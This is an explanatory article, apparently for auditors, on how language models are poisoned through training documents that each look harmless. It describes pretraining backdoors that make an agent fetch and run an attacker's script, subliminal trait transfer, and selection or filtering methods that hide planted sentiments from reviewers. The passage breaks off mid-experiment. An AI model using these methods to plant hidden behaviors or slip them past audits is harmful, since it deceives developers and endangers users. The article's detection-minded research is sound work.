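# Data poisoning by documents that are each harmless, and how to detect it

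## Data poisoning and what makes a document harmless

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the data, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The victim trains the model with their own code, usually without knowing that anything is wrong. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use the term only for this situation and call it model poisoning when the attacker also tampers with the training procedure.

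Some poisoned examples are obviously harmful, such as a sample answer that tells the user to hand over a password. Poisoning is harder to detect when each document looks ordinary and only the set as a whole teaches the harmful behavior. Reviewers can't rule out this kind of poisoning by reading documents one at a time, however carefully.

### Training, backdoors and traits

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it copied from the public web. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and turns the model into an assistant with particular manners and skills. It uses far less data, often questions paired with good answers.

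*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poison added during pretraining, the earliest stage, would survive the rest of training. The researchers pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), of which 0.1% were poison and the rest web text. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data only: instructions with sample answers, then comparisons between better and worse answers, then command-line tasks that a program could grade. The finished model was an agent that works by issuing commands on the user's computer. When a request included a file path containing a certain company's name, the agent would often download and run a script of the attacker's. The model rarely did this straight after pretraining, because it had not yet learned the format of a conversation.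 The behavior emerged with the first round of clean fine-tuning and persisted through the later rounds.

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In text, a trigger can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*). Other attacks aim to instill a trait, a lasting tendency that needs no trigger, such as a preference, a political leaning or a readiness to misbehave. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to give a model a slant that extended beyond those examples.

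Researchers measure all this with an attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts on which the model shows the behavior the attacker wanted. Slightly simplified from the review's notation, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F\big(M(x_i)\big)$$

where the $x_i$ are $n$ test prompts (with the trigger in them, if there is one), $M(x_i)$ is the poisoned model's output, and $F$ is 1 if that output shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The rate means little without a companion figure for performance on clean inputs, since a victim would notice a model that had become worse at everything.

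Hu and colleagues report a 92.7% success rate for their largest model, but they gave it 32 tries at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any try ran the attacker's command. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce the same figure. Their method is sensible, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit, but the 92.7% isn't comparable to a single-try rate from another experiment. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in 0.0% of samples. Their scores on general benchmarks stayed within a point of an unpoisoned model's, so the developers would not have noticed the poisoning from ordinary capability tests.

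Describing the amount of poison also takes two figures. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples, and the poison fraction is their share of all the training data. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a poison fraction of only 0.1% is 100 million tokens of poison.

### A short history, to 2023

Early work on poisoning neural networks used images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them to the training data of a traffic sign detector, and labeled those pictures as speed limit signs. The detector then classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a normal detector. It also mistook a real stop sign near their office for a speed limit sign when they put a Post-it note on it.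 But anyone who looked through the poisoned pictures could have caught the attack, because the labels were plainly wrong.

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) poisoned networks with correctly labeled pictures, changed too slightly for a person to notice. The network's internal representation of each poison was close to that of a target picture that the attacker wanted misread. When only the last layer was retrained, one poison was enough in all 1,099 trials. When every layer could change, one poison failed because the earlier layers adjusted and separated its representation from the target's. About 50 poisons made from varied pictures succeeded roughly 60% of the time. In a supplement, Shafahi and colleagues remark that an auditor who doesn't know the target and doesn't see the poisons side by side would probably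 not flag them. *MetaPoison* (2020) extended correctly labeled poisons to networks trained from scratch.

Researchers then turned to language models. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The aim was to make it label any sentence containing the title of a certain James Bond film as positive. Fifty poisoned examples that contained the title, in a training set of about 67,000, worked on 100% of the test sentences. Fifty that never mentioned it still worked on 49%. By 2023 researchers were poisoning the instructions and responses used for fine-tuning, and one study from that year, included in Fendley and colleagues' review, found larger models more susceptible than smaller ones. The same pattern appeared in the agent experiment of 2026, where the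 attack's success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew from 0.6 to 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

### Harmless in content, to a filter, or as a cause

A document is harmless in content if a competent reader who sees only that document finds nothing false, malicious or out of place in it. It is harmless to a filter if it passes a per-document filter, which scores each document separately and uses that score to decide whether to keep it. It is harmless as a cause if removing only that document from the training data leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

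A document can be harmless in any of these senses without being harmless in the others. The examples that never mention the film title are harmless by the standard of a filter that searches for it, but their content is not harmless. A person reading them would notice the one that strings together several words of near gibberish, ends with "is a big fat waste of time", and is labeled "positive".

By contrast, the single doctored picture of 2018 has the right label and looks like any other picture of a dog or a fish, so a reader would accept it. Yet it causes the entire attack, because without it the same network classifies about 99.5% of test pictures correctly.

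For a document that is harmless only as a cause, imagine 200 training answers that each tell users, in slightly different words, to stop taking their prescribed medicine. Any reader would object to any one of them. Yet if someone deletes one, the other 199 teach the model the same thing and nothing changes. The standard measure of such an effect is leave-one-out influence, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, defines as

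$$I(z_i) = L(\theta_{D \setminus z_i}) - L(\theta_D)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on a chosen test case, $\theta_D$ is the model after training on the full dataset $D$, and $\theta_{D \setminus z_i}$ is the model after training on everything except the example $z_i$.

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, work out how redundancy affects leave-one-out influence. In their idealized model, the data falls into groups of interchangeable examples, and any one member teaches as much as the whole group. An example is worth some amount $\rho$ if no other member of its group is in the training set, and zero otherwise. So when every group has at least two members, every example has zero leave-one-out influence, although removing an entire group still loses $\rho$. Another common measure, the Shapley value, averages an example's worth over all the orders in which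 one could add the data. It gives each of the 200 answers $\rho/200$, which is not zero but is easy to overlook.

Bai and Zhi are concerned with choosing good training data, not with attackers. Real poison seldom works from a single example, but the argument also holds when an attack needs many. If an attack needs 50 examples and the attacker supplies 200, it still works after any one of them is removed.

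An example's influence may be too small to detect even when it isn't zero. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment that retrained a small network many times, leaving out different single examples. The average outputs differed so slightly that random variation between training runs hid the differences until the number of runs became very large. Group influence is the effect of removing a whole set of examples at once. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) notes that removing a fixed share of the examples is a large change to the training data, whereas removing one example out of many is a small one.

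Whether a document is harmless in content also depends on who reads it. The most effective poison in the agent experiment was plain technical prose, such as a note about a routine server fix that mentions in passing that a certain folder path calls for a certain command. Most people would see a routine record, but a security engineer might well ask why the command downloads a script and runs it unread.

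The worst case for an auditor is a document that is harmless in all these ways but is still part of a working attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same poisoned examples can fail to produce a backdoor when a model trains on them alone, but produce a reliable one when they are mixed with clean examples. The paper concludes that nobody can reliably infer from single training examples what a model will learn.

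### Who can put documents into the data

Anyone who publishes on the web has some chance of reaching pretraining data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that success can be nearly certain. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets by buying lapsed domains that had hosted some of the images. They also found that a malicious edit to Wikipedia can survive in the copies that developers train on, even if volunteers revert it within minutes. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time, but people have since declared that they intend to poison training data. In January 2026, Landymore reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* on a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. The project aims to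 damage models generally rather than plant a hidden behavior, and it was unclear how many sites would join or how easily the companies could filter out the material.

Fewer people handle fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues treat it as usually privately curated and safe. This is fair for a company that writes all its own examples, but less so when contractors write or grade the answers, or when the whole set comes from outside. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, accordingly lists data poisoning of generative models under supply chain attacks. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on fine-tuning, assumes an attacker who can add a small number of instruction-and-response pairs to an otherwise benign set but can't change the model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. A dishonest contractor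 has roughly this level of access. A dishonest supplier is better placed because it also chooses the clean examples, which Clarke and colleagues found can determine whether the poisoning works.

Models that write training data can also poison it. An attacker can use one as a tool, as in the agent experiment, where a commercial model wrote the poisoned documents to order in dozens of styles. Poisoning can also happen without a human attacker, because a student model can pick up a trait of its teacher from data the teacher wrote, even when the content is unrelated to that trait (subliminal learning).

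### Fifty thousand pairs from a supplier

Suppose a team is about to fine-tune a language model on 50,000 question-and-answer pairs from an outside supplier. The team has the data, the model and a limited compute budget. It doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the data, what an attacker would want, or whether there is a trigger.

Reading all 50,000 pairs, at a minute each, would take one person about 21 working weeks. Reading a random sample takes less time but can easily miss the poison. If 50 of the pairs (0.1%) are poisoned, a sample of 500 has only about a 40% chance of containing at least one of them, and that one may look just like the other pairs. Measuring the leave-one-out influence of every pair would take 50,001 training runs, and the result could be zero for every pair.

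The team's auditor has five questions to work through, and each depends to some extent on the ones before it:

1. How do pairs that are each harmless combine into a behavior?
2. How many of them are enough? (About 250 documents have sufficed in some pretraining experiments; here that would be one pair in 200.)
3. What can checks on single pairs show, and what will they miss?
4. What do tests on the whole dataset add?
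5. If the evidence points to a planted behavior, which pairs are responsible for it? The answer will probably have to be a group, since every pair in that group may be harmless as a cause.

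## How harmless documents combine into a behavior

Harmless documents can combine to produce a harmful behavior in at least two ways. Each document may push the model slightly in the same direction, often for reasons unconnected with its subject, and thousands of these pushes add up to a large one. Or the documents may all be things that one kind of person would write, and the model comes to act like that person even on subjects the documents never mention. An auditor who read the whole dataset might notice a shared point of view, but would not notice a slight push that comes from a list of random numbers containing 347 instead of 982.

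### A preference carried by numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave an especially clear example of harmless documents that each push a model slightly toward a behavior. They told a language model (the teacher) that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model (the student) on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, yet it named the owl as its favorite animal much more often than before fine-tuning.

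Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They used 10,000 number sequences for each trait and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best training setting, with wolves as the trait and the model's usual system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but there was no effect with dolphins as the trait.

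Part of the explanation is mathematical. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. If the teacher has taken one small training step, then a small step of imitating its outputs can't move the student away from it, whatever the inputs are. The argument is short for a student that minimizes squared error. Let $\Delta_T$ be the teacher's small change to the shared starting weights, and let $J_x$ be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in output on the input $x$. The teacher's output on $x$ then differs from the student's by about $J_x\Delta_T$, and one imitation step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

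$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\,\lVert J_x \Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Here $x$ can be a request for numbers while $\Delta_T$ is the change that makes the teacher fond of owls. The product is positive as long as the fondness has any effect on the numbers. If the two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs is no longer $J_x\Delta_T$ and the argument fails. Consistent with this, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect drops almost to zero when the student is Qwen and the teacher is GPT-4o.

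The theorem does not guarantee that the student will ever name an owl. It covers a student that copies the teacher's full output probabilities, but the student in the experiment is trained only on the numbers the teacher produced. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the teacher that prefers owls has the same weights as the student, plus an instruction. And a positive product means only that the student moves a little toward the teacher.

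### What the numbers contain

Researchers have since offered three explanations of how the bias passes from teacher to student. Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement: raising the probability of one token unavoidably raises the probability of certain unrelated ones, so training a model to produce a particular number can also make "owl" more likely. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* presents controlled experiments in which the effect occurred without this entanglement, and traces it instead to a small set of divergence tokens, the rare places where teachers with different biases would pick different next tokens. At most positions, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write the same digit, so the student learns nothing about owls there. Excluding the divergence tokens from training eliminated the effect.

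Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied the models' internal activations. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to these activations to push a model's behavior toward a trait. Blank and colleagues subtracted the teacher's average activations under a neutral instruction from its average under the trait instruction, which gave them a vector that stood in for the trait instruction. As a student trained on the numbers the teacher wrote, its activations shifted in nearly the same direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, its numbers no longer transmitted the trait. Undoing the student's shift along its learned vector removed more than half of the acquired behavior, so the vector accounts for most of the behavior but perhaps not all of it.

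This account predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues compared the effects of adding the vector directly and of training on the numbers for 16 animals, and found a correlation of 0.75. Four animals whose vectors had no direct effect, including the raccoon and the giraffe, did not transfer at all. The account may also explain why a shared starting model matters, since each model represents "owl" in its own way. Adding a trait vector to the model OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait.

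The last two explanations fit together. Divergence tokens carry the signal in the data, and the student learns the steering vector from them. This makes auditing difficult, because an auditor can identify divergence tokens only by comparing what differently biased teachers would have written. A supplier's customer usually has neither the teachers nor a reason to suspect a particular bias, such as a preference for owls.

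Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues both found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect grew with the add-on's size, called its rank, up to a point that differed by animal (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), then shrank. It vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that plain gradient descent failed to install the vector, because a few very large gradients outweighed the small consistent one. Adam, an optimizer that rescales the updates, succeeded.

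The trait also depended on the surrounding text. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned a wolf in up to 97.9% of its answers, compared with about 1% under Qwen's usual prompt. The trait therefore behaved much like a backdoor triggered by a line of routine text.

### Concise answers that carry a sentiment

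Phantom Transfer doesn't require the training data to be number sequences, or the attacker to know which model will be trained on it. An attack that required both would be a minor worry, because few people buy number sequences as training data and a supplier often doesn't know which model its customer will train.

Draganov and colleagues started from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions. They gave the teacher model (Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1) a system prompt that made it favor one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They also asked for concise answers, which left little room for open praise. They then used about 100 search patterns per target to filter out explicit and implicit references. Another model rated each remaining answer three times for any trace of the sentiment, and they discarded the answer if any rating was above zero. The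 remaining answers look like material for training a terse assistant. For example, one answer in the pro-UK set explains an API as "A software intermediary."

Draganov and colleagues tested each student by asking it in 50 different ways to name its favorite religion, leader or country, depending on the target. The table shows how often the students named the target after training on data from Gemma-3-12B. The two GPT students trained on a random 90% of the pairs in the large set. The other three trained on 20,000 pairs and were tested on only two targets.

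| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 74% | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 96% | – | – |
| Gemma-4-12B | 38% | 6% | – | – |

Students trained on clean concise answers scored at or near zero. With only 50 questions, a rate near 70% has a standard error of more than 6 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences are hard to explain. Gemma 4 acquired almost no affection for Reagan, although it comes from the same developer as the teacher and might be expected to be the easiest target. Qwen acquired the affection for Reagan almost completely, but the affection for Catholicism only slightly. As a teacher, GPT-4.1 mostly failed to pass on affection for Stalin, and Draganov and colleagues suspect this is because it declined to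 play the part.

The sentiment also spread to neighboring answers. GPT-4.1's figure for Catholicism rises from 64% to 88% if "Christianity" and a few similar replies are counted. In a wider test with 30 public figures as targets and GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher, most targets gained, and more gained in a 27-billion-parameter student than in a 4-billion-parameter one.

Poisoned answers transfer the sentiment better when the prompts are open-ended. Draganov and colleagues had a model rate how open-ended each Alpaca prompt was, from requests for a story to arithmetic. Five thousand poisoned answers to the most open-ended prompts led the student to name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for the same number of answers to middling prompts. This makes sense if choices of wording and framing carry the sentiment, because a teacher converting 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit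 has almost no choices to make. Still, the attack worked better when the researchers added poisoned answers to constrained questions than when they added the same number of clean ones. A reader commenting on their follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, suggests that the constrained answers may carry no sentiment and that the clean ones simply counteract it.

The same method can plant a backdoor. For half of the pairs in another dataset, the teacher reworded the question under a pro-Reagan instruction and answered it under a pro-Catholic one. The other half were clean. Students then named Catholicism more often when the user's question mentioned Reagan. Draganov and colleagues found that the reverse pairing, in which mentions of Catholicism trigger pro-Reagan answers, worked much less well, and they don't know why.

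#### The failed test with steering vectors

Draganov and colleagues tested whether a steering vector could reproduce Phantom Transfer, as it should if Phantom Transfer were ordinary subliminal learning. They had Gemma-3-4B answer 500 prompts with and without the sentiment, averaged the difference in its middle-layer activations, and used the resulting vector at various strengths to generate 10,000 answers. They did not filter the answers, which openly praised the target at high strengths. Students trained on these answers still named the target or one of its neighbors less than 20% of the time in most settings. Data from the prompted teacher transferred the sentiment more effectively, even though it was much subtler.

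This result doesn't contradict Blank and colleagues, who studied numbers passed between copies of one model. The students here were a larger Gemma and an OLMo, and Blank and colleagues' results suggest that a vector's effects on neutral text are partly specific to the model that has the vector. The steering model was also smaller than the teacher in the main experiment, which may explain some of the gap. But the result is evidence against the simplest theory of Phantom Transfer, that the poison is praise that the filters missed. If that were true, openly admiring text should have been the strongest poison.

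Draganov and colleagues favor the explanation that models learn many of the same associations from human writing. If admirers of a country tend to write in certain ways, a teacher model told to admire it will drift toward those habits, and another model will associate the habits with the admiration. Some traces are easy to spot once pointed out. A judge model that knew the target was the UK rejected a list containing "bin liners", which Americans call trash bags. Yet the effect largely persisted after every example this judge flagged was removed. The researchers admit in the follow-up that they can't point to the poison in the data even when they know the target.

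### Selecting data instead of writing it

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich et al., 2026) shows that an attacker can instill a behavior just by choosing which existing examples a model trains on, without writing any new ones. The method, called logit-linear selection, starts from ordinary preference data, in which each item has a prompt $p$, a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. Training on such data makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

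The attacker describes the desired behavior in a system prompt $s$ and asks how much that prompt would increase a model's existing preference for $r^+$. If $\Pr[r \mid p, s]$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $r$ to the prompt $p$ under the system prompt $s$, the score is

$$\Delta = \big(\log \Pr[r^+ \mid p, s] - \log \Pr[r^- \mid p, s]\big) - \big(\log \Pr[r^+ \mid p] - \log \Pr[r^- \mid p]\big).$$

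In an example with invented numbers, a question about household budgets has a preferred answer and a rejected one. Under a system prompt about loving elephants, their log-probabilities are −40.0 and −52.0, a difference of 12.0. Without that prompt they are −40.5 and −52.2, a difference of 11.7. The score is 12.0 − 11.7 = 0.3, so the elephant prompt multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. Neither answer mentions an elephant, but the model's probabilities imply that the preferred one is slightly more like something an elephant lover would say. The attacker scores every pair, usually divides by length so that long answers aren't automatically favored, and keeps the pairs with the highest scores.

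Aden-Ali and colleagues explain why this works with a simplified picture of language models. They assume that the log-probability of an answer is roughly the product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and answer together:

$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r)\rangle$$

with around 10,000 dimensions. Earlier measurements on real models support this as an approximation. A behavior is then a direction, $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty system prompt, and the score measures how far a training pair points that way. Almost any pair will lean slightly toward $v$ or slightly away from it. Selection keeps the ones that lean toward it.

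A hidden direction that makes up only a small part of each example can dominate their sum. Suppose each selected example is a vector of length 1 with a component of 0.02 along $v$, and the rest of each vector points in a random direction. The sum of 10,000 such vectors has a component of 200 along $v$, while the random parts mostly cancel and their sum has a length of only about 100.

Besides any poison, the examples in a real dataset share whatever the dataset is openly meant to teach, and the effects of that lesson also add up across examples. Aden-Ali and colleagues say they use preference pairs because an ordinary set of prompts and answers already tends to point strongly in one direction, while the differences between two answers to the same prompt are more varied.

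The same framework covers subliminal learning, as Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes that share the paper's title. A teacher model given an instruction about owls generates answers that are, on average, more likely with the instruction than without it, because the average log-ratio is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The numbers it generates are therefore biased toward owls, even though no one selected them for that.

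In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset, and the researchers kept the top tenth. They removed examples directly related to the target behavior. To instill a preference for an animal, they dropped every example that mentioned it, and to teach a foreign language, they kept only examples in English. Models trained on the selected pairs, with no system prompt, brought up the animal, answered in the foreign language, or took on the persona of a tyrant. In slides for *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, co-author Shetty (2026) describes a model that, when asked about personal finance, warned of large unexpected bills, calling them "the elephant in the bushes".

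The selected data also worked on models other than the one that did the scoring. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a separate trial in which a model of only 1 billion parameters chose 25,000 pairs out of 740,000 to convey flattery of the user or general misbehavior. Every student showed more of the chosen trait than both the untrained student and one trained on a random selection. This contrasts with the number sequences, which work only between closely related models. Perhaps different models represent English sentences in similar ways but don't share the same associations between digits and owls.

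This is the most awkward case so far for the team that is about to buy 50,000 pairs. Someone wrote each selected pair in good faith, its history is clean, and a reader would probably agree that the preferred answer is better. The attack consists only of leaving other pairs out, which suppliers routinely do when they curate data.

### Teaching a sequence that never appears

*Winter Soldier* applies the idea of small pushes to pretraining. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained a model on their data. They picked a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, and looked for other texts that would teach a model the connection without containing it. They computed how training on the secret itself would change a model's weights, then adjusted the poisoned texts until training on them would change the weights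 in nearly the same direction. Only the sum of the changes had to match, so no single text had to produce the whole change. The poisoned texts share no run of tokens with the secret, so searching the corpus for the secret would find nothing.

The researchers pretrained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on as many as 10 billion tokens, and the poison worked at less than 0.005% of the data, or fewer than 500,000 tokens in 10 billion. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. They started from different random weights than the model used to make the poison, so small pushes can sometimes work without shared starting weights. Hu and colleagues used a poison fraction at least 20 times as large for their agent backdoor, though that backdoor is much more useful to an attacker.

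Two things make the result less alarming. First, the measure of success was lenient. A response token counted if the model ranked it among the 20 most likely, out of a vocabulary of about 49,000. Chance would produce a match only about once in 2,500 tries, so a match is excellent evidence that a model saw the data, but it falls far short of making the model do something. Second, the texts look nothing like natural writing. A sample in the preprint (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) includes "fulfil Clarke in a nutshell fulfil grouped". An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, and the preprint concedes that developers could easily filter them out.

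So these documents look harmless in a search for the secret, but not to a reader. *Winter Soldier* shows that the taught behavior need not appear anywhere in the corpus, even in pieces. The experiment doesn't show whether fluent prose could have the same effect at a similar poison fraction.

### Inferring who would write this

The other way harmless documents can combine is through their meaning. Suppose several documents each give the distance from an unnamed city to a different well-known city. A reader could identify the unnamed city only by combining a few of them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can draw this kind of conclusion from training data, and named the ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out of context" means that the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt.

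Across five tasks, fine-tuned models could state the hidden fact and use it in new problems without first writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. In some cases fine-tuning worked where putting the same examples in the prompt did not. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarizes other research, which found that models can also infer and describe the behavior they are being trained to display.

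A disposition can play the same role as the city. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry academic prose. They used three versions of the answers, one right-leaning, one left-leaning and one meant to be balanced. On the best tax base, the right-leaning answer cites the inefficiency of taxing capital, and the left-leaning one cites the concentration of wealth at the top. An economist could defend either, and the answers pass automated moderation.

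The models' answers shifted politically on subjects that the data never mentioned. A judge model scored the political lean of their answers on topics such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and the average shift was 0.19 to the right for one model and 0.17 to the left for the other. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. The associations extended even to physical directions, where the right-leaning model's answers favored turning right and stirring clockwise.

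Graham and colleagues also asked eight open questions about groups and social issues, such as "What do you think about immigrants?" The original GPT-4.1 gave no extreme answers, the left-leaning model gave them 1% of the time, and the model with right-leaning economics training gave them 28% of the time. The right-leaning model's rate varied by question, from 0% on gay marriage to 70% on Jewish people. With so few questions, the confidence interval for the 28% average runs from 7% to 48%.

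Some of the other evidence is weaker. On a set of prompts that push toward right-wing extremes, the models trained on balanced and right-leaning economics both scored 0.28, against 0.09 for the original, so the slant didn't cause the increase. The balanced models also moved to the right of the original on most topics. On an established opinion survey, the shifts were small, from +0.05 to +0.01 for the right-leaning model and to +0.07 for the left-leaning one. The open questions are better evidence that the slant itself spread, because the balanced model stayed at 0% on them.

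The slant doesn't have to be deliberate, so a company could introduce one into its own model by accident. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity-minded consultant, moved GPT-4.1 to the left nearly as far as the 200 left-leaning economics answers did. A hundred short replies about music, written as if by someone who likes country and dislikes filthy lyrics, led to extreme answers on 51% of the open questions. Gemma-3-12B, a smaller open model, shifted in the same directions but less.

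Graham and colleagues think that the model picks up an identity from the data and applies it elsewhere. They point to details that fit a character better than a political party. For example, a model trained on the opinions of a snobbish classical music lover became more conservative about gender but more left-wing about the environment. Betley and colleagues reported a starker example, in which training a model on facts about Hitler led it to take on his persona.

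If the spread works this way, it may be predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models showed a persona inside the training subject (a rate $a$) and outside it (a rate $b$). Across learning rates, training lengths and model families, the two were related by approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(b) = c + m\,\Phi^{-1}(a)$$

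where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $c$ and $m$ are constants. With $c = -1$ and $m = 1$, for example, a rate of 50% inside the subject goes with 16% outside it, and 84% goes with 50%. Training more gently moves a model down the line, so it spreads the persona less mainly because it teaches it less. Restricting training to the later layers did change the slope for unsafe behavior, with strong learning inside the subject and less misbehavior outside it.

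### Telling the two routes apart

Knowing which route a given dataset takes would help an auditor, because documents that work through an inferred identity share a theme that a reader can notice. Someone who reads all 200 right-leaning economics answers will see that they lean right, even if no single answer is objectionable and none hints at views on immigrants. No one has found such a theme in the concise answers of Phantom Transfer.

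Whether an effect transfers between models only partly shows which route produced it. The effect of number sequences doesn't transfer from one model family to another, so it can't come from a readable point of view, which any competent model could pick up. But the effects of Phantom Transfer and logit-linear selection do transfer, so an effect that appears in several models could have come by either route.

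Rewording the data seems like a better test, because it should remove a behavior that depends on exact tokens but not one that depends on what the documents claim. The results so far are mixed. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in the friendly tone of a chatbot and kept the content, the rate of extreme answers to open questions fell from 28% to 2%. They also tried the opposite, training a model on accurate food safety advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine. That model became more credulous about health, history and even the weather, by roughly half as much as one trained on actual pseudoscience. Tone evidently accounts for much of an effect that at first looks like inference from opinions. Phantom Transfer, however, mostly survives rewording by another model.

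Another approach is to put some of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. A model that can infer what kind of author would write them should start imitating that author at once. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers, presented as its own past replies. This reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning on new economics questions. On other subjects the model moved in the same direction, but usually much less. So part of the shift looks like inference the model can make from the prompt alone, and training adds a good deal more. If a model didn't shift in this test, that would be only weak evidence against inference, because *Connecting the Dots* found hidden facts that models could learn from training but not from a prompt.

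The two routes may be one process described at different levels. In Aden-Ali and colleagues' account, "conservative economist" is a direction like any other, and each of the 200 answers leans toward it. The inference would then just be the sum of the answers' individual effects. One could test this by scoring Graham and colleagues' answers with the logit-linear formula, using a system prompt that describes a conservative, and seeing whether the scores predict how far each subset of answers shifts the model. Graham and colleagues suggest looking for a single internal vector behind the shifts on all subjects.

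Adding contrary evidence would separate the accounts more sharply. The 200 right-leaning answers could be joined by 20 in the same dry voice that defend a wealth tax or a higher minimum wage. If the effects of individual answers simply add up, the new answers should cancel 20 of the others and weaken the shift by about a tenth, both on economics and on unrelated subjects. If the model is inferring who the author is, the new answers make "conservative" a worse explanation and "economist who follows the evidence" a better one. The shift on unrelated subjects should then shrink by much more than a tenth, even while most of the economics answers still lean right.

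## How clean data can strengthen the poison

Examples that contradict a planted behavior often weaken it. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a trait almost stopped passing from teacher to student when an unbiased teacher wrote a quarter of the data. But clean data can also strengthen the behavior, as with the poisoned examples that produced a backdoor only when mixed with clean data. Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the false belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

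### Number lists that lead to German

The main experiment adds a trigger to subliminal learning. A teacher model, told to respond only in German, continued lists of numbers for users who gave a particular first name. The same model, without that instruction, wrote the clean examples for users who gave other names or none. Clarke and colleagues kept an answer only if it was a plain list of 5 to 10 whole numbers, so no training example contained any German words. They also discarded lists that included numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 and 666. They then fine-tuned students (copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters) and asked them ordinary questions with and without the trigger name.

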